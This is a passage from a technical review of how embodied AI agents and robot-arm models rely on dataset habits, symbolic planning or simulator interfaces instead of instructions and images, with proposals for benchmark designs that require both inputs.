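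The description "the model ignores language" fits some models much better than others. It fairly describes where OpenVLA-OFT goes on LIBERO-Object. It is wrong for π0, whose gripper went to a place determined by the new request in 197 of 200 episodes, although it never reached the requested object. In π0.5, the instruction affects movement in two ways, and the less useful effect is usually stronger.

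Chen and colleagues reached a compatible view by a different method. During an episode, they replaced the part of π0.5's internal state that carries the image and instruction with the same part computed from another task. The arm finished nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 episodes, and in none of the controls. It never completed the other task, which is unsurprising because the replacement also kept it from using the live image.

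### Amplifying the instruction, or only part of it

If the instruction's influence is merely too weak, amplifying it should help. Fang and colleagues tried this with Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), which is close to the steering that Zhan and colleagues used. From the movements predicted with and without the instruction, CAG calculates:

a = a_without + ω × (a_with − a_without)

Suppose the model would move the arm 2 cm to the left without the instruction and 1 cm to the left with it. With ω = 1.5, the setting used for π0.5, the arm moves 0.5 cm to the left. With ω = 3, it moves 1 cm to the right.

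On LIBERO-CF, CAG raised π0.5's success on new requests from 13.2% to 16.8%. When Fang and colleagues trained a separate model to supply the prediction without the instruction, success rose to 21.7%, and the share of episodes in which π0.5 completed the usual task instead of the requested one fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. The instruction must therefore have shifted the arm's movements in a useful direction at least sometimes. But even with the separate model, π0.5 failed on nearly four in five new requests, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%.

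Zhang and colleagues identified one reason for the limited gain. CAG amplifies everything the instruction does, including the pull towards a remembered place. With the alphabet soup moved, it cut π0.5's reaches from 21 to 5 in 50 episodes, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. Their own method, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), treats the two routes differently:

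v_new = v + 5 × v_g − v_d

Here v is the model's predicted motion, v_g is the change in that prediction due to the grounding pathway, and v_d is the change due to the direct pathway. PSG needs no retraining and receives no information about where the object is.

| π0.5 | Original LIBERO, success | Objects moved (Object suite), reaches / success | New requests (LIBERO-PRO), success |
|---|---|---|---|
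| Unmodified | 96.7% | 22.0% / 16.6% | 29.6% |
| With CAG | 87.7% | 26.6% / 16.4% | 32.1% |
| With PSG | 95.2% | 52.6% / 40.8% | 34.3% |

PSG doesn't change the trained weights, so the extra successes must come from abilities that π0.5 already had. A failure on a moved object is therefore poor evidence that a model can't see the object or can't grasp it in a new place. Zhang and colleagues chose PSG's two weights using some of the tasks and starting positions in the evaluation. On episodes that shared neither, success still doubled, from 13.9% to 28.2%, though the gain in points was smaller.

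PSG can only amplify grounding that a model already has. On the Object suite with moved objects, the model using PSG never reached the BBQ sauce, whose name drew no particular attention to it in the image. With PSG, π0 made 6 reaches in 500 episodes and had no successes. On new requests, π0.5 also improved only slightly.

An agent can also reach the right object and still fail the task. For LIBERO-Goal targets more than 30 cm from their usual place, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's own grounding signal with a push towards the object's true position. The arm then reached 81% of the targets but completed only 18% of the tasks. On six of LIBERO-PRO's 20 Goal and Spatial tasks with moved objects, none of the ten methods they compared ever succeeded, although π0.5 reached the target in most episodes on five of the six. Low scores on moved objects can therefore result from going to the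 wrong place, failing to grasp or place the object, or perhaps from tasks that are close to impossible. Testers should report where the arm went as well as whether it succeeded.

Chen and colleagues instead changed the training data. They added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes, and trained on the matching pairs together. π0.5's success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%, and on a real arm, success at new positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40 trials. An early version of the LIBERO data reduced success on the original tasks from 94% to 24%. It mirrored each Object scene front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Adding a shift, or mirroring left to right, made the scenes look different enough for the model to select the correct movement.

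## Deciding between dataset bias and symbolic planning

Dataset bias, symbolic planning and help from the interface could each explain how agents succeed with so little input. A robot arm that closes its gripper where the butter used to be is repeating something from its training data. GPT-4o's score of 58% on EB-ALFRED without images needs an at least partly different explanation, because nobody had trained it on that benchmark.

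According to the dataset-bias explanation, agents repeat regularities in the data. For example, bowls are usually in cabinets, cleaning comes before placing, and a particular set of groceries goes with a particular request. Training rewards the recorded action or the right end state, regardless of how the agent chose what to do. This explains why robot arms grasp at empty air, and why ALFRED agents stop after the last placement even when the instructions continue.

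The symbolic-planning explanation is kinder to the agents. Household tasks really are sequences of actions with preconditions and effects, so a capable planner should need few images, and its success without them is nothing to worry about. A planner treats the state of the room as a set of facts. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, write the state that follows an action as

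T(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), provided that pre(a) ⊆ s

where s is the current set of facts, pre(a) contains the facts that action a requires, add(a) those it makes true and del(a) those it makes false. In a simplified version of the bowl task, cleaning requires that the agent is holding the bowl and standing at the sink. It deletes "the bowl is dirty" and adds "the bowl is clean". Starting from the goal of a clean bowl in a cabinet, a planner can work out that it must take the bowl, clean it and then place it, all without looking at anything.

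However, the rules don't reveal where the bowl is. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) uses ALFWorld as a stress test because objects can be inside closed receptacles, where a single view of the room can't show them.

In the interface explanation, the simulator supplies this missing fact through commands that do the searching or through side channels such as ALFWorld's action list. This explanation is about where the agent gets its information, while dataset bias and symbolic planning are about how it chooses its steps, so it can be true alongside either of them.

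### Why ALFRED can't separate habit from planning

ALFRED's demonstrations come from a planning program, so a model that copies them perfectly will produce a planner's output whether or not it can plan. ALFRED has only seven task types, so a table of seven fixed sequences, filled in with object names, would list the same main steps as a planner. Testing with new rooms or objects doesn't distinguish the table from a planner, because the correct order of steps stays the same.

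A high score on ALFWorld could also come from either symbolic planning or fixed sequences. *NeSyPr* (2025) reports that each of ALFWorld's 3,554 tasks comes with a problem file that a symbolic planner can use, and it uses such a planner to get optimal plans for 549 training tasks. Patrol instead solves the unseen games with fixed sequences.

Object placements are slightly more informative. According to *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), ALFWorld places each object at random among the receptacles that its game engine allows for that object. Memorising that the bowl is in cabinet 4 therefore wouldn't help an agent. It could learn that bowls tend to be in cabinets, but it could also have learned that from ordinary text. Chen and Chen expect that a script like Patrol would do worse in less regular layouts, but those layouts would also slow down a planner that searched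 the most likely places first.

### Success without training on the benchmark

Planning explains GPT-4o's text-only run on EB-ALFRED better than memorised object placements do. GPT-4o may have seen ALFRED's published data in its general training, but remembering placements would hardly have helped, since the simulator searches for the objects. The model had to supply a workable order of actions for each request.

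But its prompt contained ten worked examples. A model that copied the steps of the most similar example and changed the nouns would look just like a planner.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested how much this kind of copying matters on ALFWorld. ReAct is a prompting method in which a model alternates written thoughts with actions. Its creators gave the model two worked examples of the same task type as the request. Verma and colleagues changed the examples and left the request and the game alone. The figures below come from the published version of the study, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*

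| Model | Two examples of the same type | One example of each type | Two examples of another type | Same type, with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6% | 32% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 50.7% | prompt too long | 5.2% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 26.7% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 50% | 6.6% | 50% |

When given two examples of a different task type, no model completed more than 6.6% of the tasks. For cleaning tasks, both examples showed how to cool something, which differs from cleaning mainly in the appliance and the verb. An older version of GPT-4 failed all 60 of its tasks in this condition, including the ten cleaning tasks.

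Some of these failures may have occurred because the examples didn't show the necessary commands. Examples of cooling, for instance, don't show how to word the command for cleaning. Another test largely avoids this problem by having GPT-3.5-Instruct put two objects somewhere after seeing examples with one object, which contain every type of command it needs. A planner would repeat the one-object procedure for the second object, but the model's success rate was 9%, compared with 52% after examples with two objects.

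Bhambri and colleagues conclude that these models retrieve and adapt the examples instead of reasoning. That seems right for the models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, but it is less clear for GPT-4o on EB-ALFRED. Removing its ten examples lowered its success on the basic requests to about 40%, so the examples matter a good deal, but it had also learned something about household procedures in training. A run with neither images nor examples would give a better idea of how much.

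### Changing the names and keeping the logic

Renaming separates planning from familiarity more cleanly. Researchers have mostly done this in Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a version called Mystery Blocksworld, in which "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "hand empty" becomes "harmony".

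*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) prints the rules in their disguised form. To perform "succumb" on an object, "pain" must be true of it. Afterwards, "province", "planet" and "harmony" are true and "pain" is false. This is the rule for putting a block down, which requires the hand to be holding the block and leaves the block clear and on the table and the hand empty. A symbolic planner solves both versions equally easily because it doesn't use the words' meanings. GPT-4 solved 106 problems with the ordinary names and 3 with the disguised ones.

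*PlanBench* (2022) reports that GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 problems with deceptive names, such as "attack", and 12 of 600 with random ones. Replacing words that might have misled the model with meaningless ones didn't improve its performance.

A low score could still come from general confusion, but the model's output can help identify the cause. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) trained a language model on planning problems and then tested it on the disguised version. The model solved none of the disguised problems. It tended to write the original Blocksworld actions, which didn't exist in the new problem, even when the researchers supplied the first step. This is good evidence that the model was repeating patterns from its training.

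The closest household results are the synonym results in the last column of the table above. Bhambri and colleagues changed 36 names in the worked examples, such as "cabinet" to "cupboard" and "microwave" to "oven", but kept the original names in the request and the game. GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate collapsed and GPT-4's fell by more than half, but GPT-3.5-Instruct's hardly changed. Claude completed only four fewer of its 60 tasks, too small a drop to support the researchers' description of a severe impact. The test also mixes planning with copying, because a model that copies "cupboard" from an example issues a command that the game doesn't recognise.

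A full household version would change every name consistently in the request, the observations, the commands and the action list. It would also state each action's preconditions and effects in the new vocabulary. Neutral labels such as "act3", which *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses for Blocksworld, would avoid misleading associations. Two precautions seem important:

- Leave out worked examples of the same task type, since a model could copy their steps in any vocabulary.
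- Tell the agent where the objects are, or allow it many more steps. Once "bowl" has become "obj7", the agent can't guess that it is probably in a cabinet, and a good planner might fail just because it ran out of time to search.

An agent that succeeded on this test would be planning from the stated rules. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have memorised the benchmark's task structure, or it might be using general knowledge learned from other text, such as that people wash bowls in sinks. Such knowledge is useful for a household robot, even though applying it isn't planning in the strict sense.

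### What each explanation predicts

An agent that relies on dataset bias should keep taking the action that was correct in its training data, even when a tester changes which action is correct. An agent that plans symbolically should succeed after any such change, as long as it has the rules, the goal and the relevant facts. If it gets those facts from the interface, its success should depend on whether the text and commands still reveal the state of the room.

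An agent that carries on after a failed action may be relying on dataset bias, but it may also be a planner that works out all its steps at the start and never checks the room again. Only a planner that updates its facts would detect that a bowl is still dirty after a failed cleaning and try again.

| Change | Dataset bias | Symbolic planning | Help from the interface | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
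| New order of steps | Keeps the old order | Follows the new order | Little effect | ALFRED agents completed at most 9.2% of tasks with one added step; robot arms tended to reach first for the usual item |
| New names for objects and actions | Fails or uses the old names | No effect | No effect if the action list has the new names | GPT-4 fell from 106 Blocksworld problems to 3; synonyms in ALFWorld examples had mixed effects |
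| Moved objects | Goes to the old place | Goes to the new place once it knows where that is | Succeeds if a command or list finds the object | Most robot arms went to the old place; the strongest ALFWorld agent usually followed joint changes to its observation and list |
| Unseen goals | Does a familiar task instead | Succeeds | No clear prediction | Two Qwen3 models completed 55% and 58% of ALFWorld tasks of types left out of their fine-tuning; ReAct agents with examples of another type completed at most 6.6% |
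| Failed actions | Continues with the next step | Tries again after checking the facts | Recovers when the text or list reveals the failure | The strongest ALFWorld agent retried at once in 13 of 403 cases, but usually recovered later with help from the list |

Dataset bias best predicts the behaviour of the ALFRED agents and robot arms. They learned from demonstrations of the benchmark's own tasks, and they keep to the order of actions and the places shown in those demonstrations.

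Language models on ALFWorld are harder to classify. Completing more than half of the tasks of an unfamiliar type takes more than pure repetition, but the new types were similar to the old ones. For example, cooling an object and placing it has the same structure as heating and placing it. After failed actions, the strongest agent behaved as the interface explanation predicts.

### Giving the model only part of the job

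Researchers have also separated perception from planning by replacing one of them with a more reliable source. *OPEx* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2024) did this on ALFRED with an agent that used GPT-4 to split each request into sub-tasks and carry them out. The agent completed 35.9% of validation tasks in unseen rooms, and 59.4% when given perfect information about distances and the outlines of objects. Removing the separate planner lowered success only to 30.6%, though GPT-4 still chose the actions and could do some of the planning itself.

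Better vision added almost 24 points on ALFRED, but removing images did not lower GPT-4o's score on EB-ALFRED, where the simulator finds objects and moves the agent to them. Although the two agents also differ, this contrast is some of the best evidence for the interface explanation.

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese et al., 2025) compared two ways of using a vision-language model. In one, the model chooses the actions itself. In the other, it only answers questions such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and a symbolic planner uses the answers to choose the actions. *ViPlan* tested each method on 75 Blocksworld problems and 75 simulated household tasks.

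Five open models solved an average of 9% of the Blocksworld problems when they chose actions directly and 46% when they supplied facts to a planner. The models evidently saw the blocks well enough, so most of their difficulty with direct control was in planning. The order reversed on the household tasks, where they solved 34% by direct control and 5% by supplying facts. Direct control probably worked better there than on Blocksworld because the models know common household procedures and have no such routine for an arbitrary stack of blocks, rather than because they are better at symbolic planning in a kitchen.

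Merler and colleagues also replaced the images with blank ones for one model, InternVL3.5 38B. Its success rate fell from 16% to 4% on Blocksworld but stayed at 24% on the household tasks. Memorised placements are again unlikely to explain this, because the model had no training on these tasks. The agent probably relied on a side channel. It receives a text description, based on simulator data, of the objects outside its view, and its high-level actions need no precise movement.

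Merler and colleagues checked that a symbolic planner could solve every household task when it had the true state of the room, so the poor results when a model supplied the facts were due to the model's wrong answers. An episode can require up to 120 answers, and one wrong answer can spoil the plan. If a model were right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 120 right in only 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%, of episodes. Even the strongest models were right less than 90% of the time about whether something was open, within reach or next to something else.

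Hidden objects cause a further problem. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, describe a ViPlan task where the bowl is inside a cabinet. The model has no indication of this, so the planner repeatedly sends the robot to a bowl it can't see. They propose tracking several possible states, such as the bowl being in the cabinet or not, and choosing a plan that works in all the likely ones. In their experiments, this had a higher success rate than treating each answer as certain.

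He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, seem to have reached the opposite result on household tasks. They had GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL-235B turn images and an instruction into a formal problem file, which a symbolic planner then solved. On two sets of Blocksworld problems and 150 ALFRED tasks, this did much better than asking the models for a plan.

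Differences in set-up probably explain the disagreement. He et al. selected four to six images per ALFRED task that together showed all the relevant objects, so none were hidden in cabinets. Their models also had to write the whole plan at once, while ViPlan's could revise theirs after every action. For Qwen, the facts about the starting state were the weakest part of the file. GPT-5.2 largely overcame this weakness, although the ALFRED tasks remained difficult.

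Albinhassan and colleagues come closest to isolating planning on ALFWorld itself. Their agent first explores the room through its camera and records the facts that the task requires, then plans from those facts without further images. It never receives the list of admissible actions. The researchers compared several ways of planning from the same recorded facts, using Qwen3.5-27B on the 134 unseen games.

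| Planning method | Success |
|---|---|
| The model writes a plan | 15.4% |
| The model reasons at length first | 16.9% |
| Constraints only | 32.3% |
| Search only | 29.2% |
| Constraints and search | 95.5% |

The constraints stop the model from writing any action whose preconditions don't hold. They work like ALFWorld's action list, except that the program calculates them from facts the agent has gathered, so they can't reveal a bowl it hasn't found. The search tries sequences of actions and estimates how far from the goal each one ends. The two work much better together because the constraints still allow useless actions, and without them the search may favor a sequence that contains an impossible action.

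These results support symbolic planning as a description of the tasks, but not of what the language model does unaided. Given the right facts and rules, a planner solves nearly all the tasks, and the complete agent typically needed only four to six images per task, averaged over ALFWorld and a second household benchmark. The language model rarely produced a working plan, even when given the facts. It may still have gotten most individual actions right, since successful plans averaged eight actions, and a model that got each action right 79% of the time would complete only 15% of eight-action plans. An agent that gets feedback after every action can correct some of its mistakes, so ALFWorld's usual text format requires less planning than this test.

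The experiment does not test whether agents understand the request, because the researchers took each goal from the benchmark's symbolic annotation instead of the written instruction. Most of the remaining failures came from vision. Across the three model sizes, the agent failed to gather the right facts in about 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks, and had usable facts but missed the goal in 1%. A typical error was overlooking a small object that blended into its background, such as a fork on a table.

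## Building a benchmark that needs both inputs

Most shortcuts in household benchmarks come from design decisions. LIBERO-Object has one task per scene, ALFWorld lists the commands that will work, and EB-ALFRED has the simulator search for objects. A designer who wants success to depend on both the instruction and the images has to make different decisions, and can calculate the effect of many of them before running any agent.

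An invented kitchen has four open shelves, a sink and a table, with a bowl, a cup, a plate, a pan and a jug on the shelves. Each request is to clean one of these objects and put it on the table. The agent uses high-level actions, so the shortest solution takes six steps: go to the right shelf, take the object, go to the sink, clean the object, go to the table, and put the object on it. As in ALFWorld, an episode ends after fifty steps.

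### Deciding what success should certify

The designer should start by writing down what a high score is meant to show, because that determines which inputs an agent may have. In the kitchen task, it should show that the agent worked out from the request which object to fetch and found it by looking. It doesn't need to show that the agent can steer an arm, so the simulator can control the arm.

Wei and colleagues similarly separated decision-making from physical execution in SCOPER. The same rule-based program carries out every agent's commands, so agents fail because of their decisions, not a clumsy grasp. However, this means a SCOPER score is not evidence that a robot could do the chore with its own arm.

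*TaskGround* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents FullHome, a set of 400 household tasks with indirect requests. In one, a grandmother mentions that rain is coming into her office and asks the robot to get her cup and a small table ready there. The robot should close the window, clean the table and the cup, and put the cup on the table, although she spells out none of these steps. The agent receives a complete symbolic description of the home, including the open window, so FullHome can test whether an agent interprets a request in context but not whether it can see.

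### Making the instruction necessary

If every scene allows several goals, an agent can't infer the request from the scene alone. In a kitchen with five equally likely requests, an agent that sees the room but gets no instruction can expect to succeed at most 20% of the time. The requests have to be balanced within each scene, because if half of them were for a bowl, an agent that always fetched the bowl would score 50%.

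In the current design, though, an agent with no instruction can exceed this ceiling. Fetching and cleaning all five objects takes thirty steps, so the agent could put everything on the table and succeed every time. To prevent this, the scoring has to count an episode as a failure if the agent moves an object the request did not mention.

*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot-arm benchmark, formally requires every scene to have at least two goals that the robot could physically achieve, only one of which matches the instruction. When the instruction specifies a type of object, the scene also contains five objects of other types. When it specifies an attribute such as colour or size, the scene contains two more objects of the same type, and when it specifies a position, the scene contains one more.

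Choosing at random among these candidates would pick the right object in about 17% of episodes for type, 33% for attribute and 50% for position. After fine-tuning, π0.5 reached the requested object in 82%, 81% and 46%, respectively. The type and attribute results are good evidence that it used the instruction, but the position result is about what guessing would give. Two other models, GR00T N1.7 and Motus, also reached the right object in about half of the position tasks. Adding more candidates would lower the success rate of random guessing, but it would also crowd the scenes, and the layout program would have to guarantee that exactly one object fits the instruction.

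Zhao and colleagues also changed the instruction in 100 fixed scenes. π0.5 reached the named object in 74% of them, and in 72% when the instruction named a different object. With an empty instruction, it reached some object every time and lifted one in 64% of episodes. Since the arm often grasps something even without a request, the scoring should credit only the requested object.

In *OmniSmartHome* (2026), a test for smart-home assistants, the easy gesture tasks have one device and one person. Harder ones add more devices, and then people who aren't speaking. When there is only one device, the agent can succeed without understanding the gesture, so the task tests only the other skills it requires.

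### Making the images necessary

Some requests should depend on a fact the agent can get only from the images. In the kitchen, the designer could add a second cup and ask for the red one, or for the one to the left of the sink. The scoring then has to check that the agent used the requested cup. A rule like ALFRED's, which accepts any clean bowl, would let an agent succeed without telling the cups apart.

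In SCOPER's easier mode, the agent names a category and the simulator picks the object by a fixed rule. Nearly half of the tasks have several objects of the target's category. In the harder mode, the agent must find objects without a search command and point to the one it wants in its own images. On the tasks with several similar objects, GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 38.7% to 29.8% in the harder mode, although it had three times as many calls. Part of that drop comes from losing the search command, so the drop overstates how hard it is to tell objects apart.

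*ROAM-Bench* (Ran, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tests exploration in simulated homes and other buildings. In its object-moving tasks, the agent must pick up the specified object and put it at the destination. All seven models tested failed most often before picking up the correct object, mainly because they picked up the wrong one.

A request can also leave the object unnamed. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) gives rules for rewriting a list such as "Turn off the TV, open the lamp, close the cabinet door" as a request to make the living room presentable and quiet for a guest. The rewritten request must not name the objects or reveal the order of steps. But turning off the TV is an obvious way to make a room quiet, so an agent might do it without looking. Some scenes should therefore have the TV already off. Wei and colleagues do this with taps, which are running in only some of SCOPER's scenes.

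Scenes where the right response is to do nothing need matching scenes where the agent has to act. *Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) tested three models on a real robot arm with requests such as putting a pen to the left of a block. When the pen was already there, the arm correctly stayed still in 75% to 95% of trials. When it had to move the pen, it succeeded in only 5% to 15%. The arm tended to stay still in both cases, so the first result is weak evidence of good perception.

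Requiring vision adds work, because the images have to be correct. *CausGround* (2026) reports that some images from VirtualHome, an older household simulator, contradicted the simulator's record of the room, so the researchers corrected them with an image-editing model. People should also attempt the tasks. Ten people attempted SCOPER's tasks in both modes and failed 78 of 1,740 episodes. Wei and colleagues traced none of these failures to an ambiguous request or success condition.

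### Placements, duplicate inputs and wrong attempts

Object placements should vary independently of the request. If the bowl is on the same shelf in 70% of episodes, an agent that always goes there scores 70% without looking. If all four shelves are equally likely, its first guess is right 25% of the time. IQUAD V1's random room arrangements served the same purpose. The drawback is that some objects end up in places where nobody would keep them.

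Random placement doesn't help if another input reveals which shelf the object is on. Albinhassan and colleagues withheld both the list of admissible actions and the simulator's symbolic description of the scene from their agents, on ALFWorld and on VirtualHome. Withholding the list can create a new problem, because ALFWorld agents then also lose the exact names of the furniture. SCOPER avoids this by giving every agent the same fixed vocabulary, whatever is in the room. Only 2% to 3% of failed episodes contained badly formatted output.

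A benchmark needs a separate test of whether text descriptions can replace its images. Wei and colleagues replaced SCOPER's images with captions that GPT-6 Astra had written for each frame without knowing the request. With these captions, Astra completed 14.1% of the tasks, compared with 6.1% with black images and 42.1% with the real ones. The captions left out much of what the tasks required, whereas ALFWorld's descriptions name every object in view.

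With placements balanced and leaks removed, an agent without images can still search by trial and error, going to each shelf in turn and issuing "take bowl" every time. Even if it never learns which attempt worked, it will be holding the bowl after eight steps and can finish in twelve. A fifty-step limit doesn't prevent this, and neither would the thirty-step limit that *HeMeR* (2026) uses for ALFWorld. Patrol, which also has to open cupboards, averages about ten steps in unseen rooms and eleven in seen ones.

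A limit of six steps would bring this agent down to 25%, but it would also fail a sighted agent that made one harmless detour. It is better to limit wrong attempts. An agent that may try to take an object only once can still look at as many shelves as it likes first. This also works with closed cupboards, where even an agent with perfect vision has to open several doors. The table shows how the ceilings change as each rule is added to those above it.

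| Rule | Best score without the instruction | Best score without images |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: one request per scene, objects always on the same shelves | 100% | 100% |
| Five equally likely requests in every scene | 100%, by cleaning everything | 100% |
| Moving any other object counts as failure | 20% | 100% |
| Every shelf equally likely | 20% | 100%, by trying every shelf |
| One attempt to take an object | 20% | 25% |

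An agent with neither input has to guess both the object and the shelf, so it scores at most 5%. Allowing two attempts would let an agent without images score up to 50%.

Episodes still need a step limit, or they would never end, and the limit should grow with the task. Ran and colleagues allow 25 actions per room. Tight limits discourage checking, as one of Wei and colleagues' experiments shows. They gave an agent a memory and had it verify the effect of each action, but set no rule to limit its exploration and retries. The agent stopped too early much less often, but 56.1% of its episodes ran out of calls.

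### Failed actions and new orders

Next, some actions should fail in a way that is visible only in the images. Suppose the first attempt at cleaning leaves the object dirty in half of the kitchen's episodes, and nothing in the text indicates this. An agent that never checks can then score at most 50%. The designer has to allow enough steps for a second try. A slip while taking the bowl from the right shelf shouldn't count as a wrong attempt.

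SCOPER has 180 tasks in which something goes wrong, such as a slipped grasp or a dish that becomes dirty again. Each has a twin that is identical except that nothing goes wrong, and the limit on calls allows for the extra steps that recovery takes. GPT-6 Astra completed 72.8% of the twins and 59.6% of the versions with failures. Molmo2-ER-4B, a much weaker model, fell only from 11.7% to 9.4%, because it rarely succeeded even when nothing went wrong. The better measure is how often an agent succeeds when a failure actually occurs, which was 70.8% for Astra and 16.4% for Molmo2-ER-4B.

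Finally, the test should include sequences of steps that never occur in training, which new rooms alone don't provide. In *ESCAPE*, Qian, He and colleagues (2026) report that their agent completes 60.8% of ALFRED's test tasks in unseen rooms, and 56.0% without the step-by-step instructions. They took the part that interprets language from an earlier agent and concentrated on navigation and handling objects. Their high score shows how much agents have improved at finding their way around new rooms, but the tasks still follow ALFRED's seven patterns.

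In the kitchen, a longer request could combine three errands: moving the bowl to the table, the cup to the sink and the plate to a shelf. The designer could hold out two of the six possible orders, bowl–cup–plate and cup–plate–bowl, for the test and train on the other four, in which every errand still comes first, second and third at least once. An agent that fails the test would then be struggling with the new order, not with an unfamiliar errand.

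The final state is the same in all six orders, so the scoring has to track the order of the agent's actions during the episode. FullHome does this for some of its tasks. In the rainy office example, the agent has to close the window before it cleans the table, and clean the table before it puts the cup there. Such constraints take more work to write, and they should have a practical reason, or the test will penalise sensible alternatives.

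### How many episodes it takes

A ceiling is useful only if the benchmark has enough episodes to tell a real agent's score from it. Suppose the ceiling is 20%, and the designer wants an 80% chance of detecting that an agent with a true success rate of p is better, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of episodes is roughly

n = [(1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.2)]²

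For an agent with a true success rate of 30%, the expression in square brackets is (0.784 + 0.385) / 0.1, or 11.7, so n is about 140. If the designer doesn't know the ceiling and has to run a blind agent for comparison, each agent needs about twice as many episodes.

| Agent's true success rate | Episodes, against a known ceiling of 20% | Episodes for each agent, against a blind agent that truly scores 20% |
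|---|---|---|
| 25% | 530 | 1,100 |
| 30% | 140 | 290 |
| 40% | 36 | 80 |
| 60% | 10 | 25 |

EmbodiedBench has fifty tasks per subset, so a test on a single subset could easily fail to detect a 20-point effect of removing the images. Running both agents on the same episodes and comparing them case by case usually reduces the number of episodes needed. On a real robot, every episode takes someone's time. Tien-Smith and colleagues ran 900 episodes per model, including 300 on new combinations of familiar objects and descriptions. Their best model scored 52.0% on those 300, and the 95% interval still runs from 46.4% to 57.6%.

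A known ceiling reduces the number of episodes needed because it has no measurement error of its own. But the ceiling holds only if no input gives away the request, so the designer should still run a blind agent to check. A blind score clearly above 20% in the kitchen would mean that some input does.

### What to report beside success

A success rate is much easier to interpret alongside a few other results:

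- Success with each input removed, and with all of them removed, next to the ceiling calculated from the design. The figures should be separate for each type of task, and repeated runs help to identify lucky guesses, as in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*.
- The score of a scripted reference. Chen and Chen recommend publishing one beside every success rate, together with the agent's score when the interface is disturbed. Their whole protocol, LOOKOUT, takes 15 to 40 minutes per agent on one graphics processor, so cost is hardly an obstacle for text games.
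- Paired counterfactual success, which is the share of pairs where the agent succeeds at both of two different requests in the same scene. An agent that ignores the request and always does the same task never passes a pair. One that guesses among five goals passes 4%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time passes 64% if its failures are independent. LIBERO-CF's scenes would suit this measure.
- The first object the agent touches. Zhang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues used similar records to find out where an arm was heading when it failed. In InstructMove, GR00T N1.7 reached the requested type of object in 76% of episodes but lifted it in only 17%, so its low success rate is mostly a problem of grasping.

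Separate figures for each type of task matter even in a carefully designed benchmark. InternVL3.5-38B, which had the best overall score on SCOPER with black images (7.4%), completed 11.9% of the observation-dependent tasks in one of the two simulators, compared with 16.7% with real images. That is the highest score with black images on any group of tasks, even though these tasks were meant to require observation. Some of them call for action only if a condition holds, so an agent that sees nothing may sometimes be right to do nothing, though Wei and colleagues don't test this explanation.

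The ratio of the score without images to the score with them can also mislead. On SCOPER, Embodied-R1.5 scored 8.2 with images and 5.2 without, while Astra scored 42.1 and 6.1. Embodied-R1.5 kept a larger share of its score because images had added only 3 points, not because SCOPER was easier for it to solve without them.

In ROAM-Bench, Ran and colleagues count an episode as a success only if the outcome is right and the agent made the observations and interactions that the task requires. To count the mugs in a home, for example, the agent has to see every mug and check every room. GPT-5.6-sol gave a correct outcome in 34.4% of tasks but met both conditions in only 19.2%. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 73.2% and 69.2%, and people scored 84% on both.

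Across the seven models, 206 outcomes were correct without the required observations. In 106 of them, the task was to report the direction of the starting point after visiting two landmarks, which the agent could work out without luck from position data it had received. The other 100 are more suspicious. In 85 of those, the agent had missed at least one required object, and one model correctly reported six mirrors after seeing five. This check detects correct outcomes without the required observations, but it can't detect when an agent ignores evidence in its images, so it can't replace a counterfactual test.

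### Objections to altered benchmarks

Some of these tests create situations that would never occur in a home. No household robot will receive a list of false "take" commands, and Chen and Chen warn that people could use their tests to dismiss agents whose reliance on the action list is harmless in practice. That objection is fair for decoys, which are meant to show what an agent relies on and shouldn't lower its main score. It is much weaker for moved objects, a second cup or a dish that is still dirty after washing, because these are ordinary events and leaving them out makes a benchmark less realistic.

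Some evidence also suggests that results from altered benchmarks carry over to real scenes. Wei and colleagues compared six agent designs, all using the same language model, on 2,387 decisions from recordings of a real robot. The agents ranked in almost the same order as in SCOPER. However, they only had to predict the next command and never had to deal with the effects of a bad one. Zhao and colleagues say they have not established whether InstructMove scores predict performance on real robots.

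A more serious objection is that an agent may fail under a disturbance because the disturbance is unfamiliar, regardless of how well the agent perceives the scene. Spa-Bench largely avoids this problem by testing a new combination of familiar parts. In training, the robot learns "upside-down" with a striped cup. It also picks up an upside-down white cup, but the instruction mentions only a white cup. In the test, an upright and an upside-down white cup stand side by side, and the robot is told to pick up the upside-down one.

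The three models that completed the full test succeeded in 67.5–73.3% of trials with combinations from training and 40.7–52.0% with new ones. Tien-Smith and colleagues repeated the trial on 120 of the new scenes with an instruction that named the target directly, and success rose from 41.7–60.8% to 81.7–89.2%, so the arms could evidently make the movements. The direct instructions had also appeared in training, so familiar wording might explain part of the gain, but a large gap remained after the researchers paraphrased both kinds of instruction. Scenes that required no action never occurred in training, so failures there are still open to the objection.

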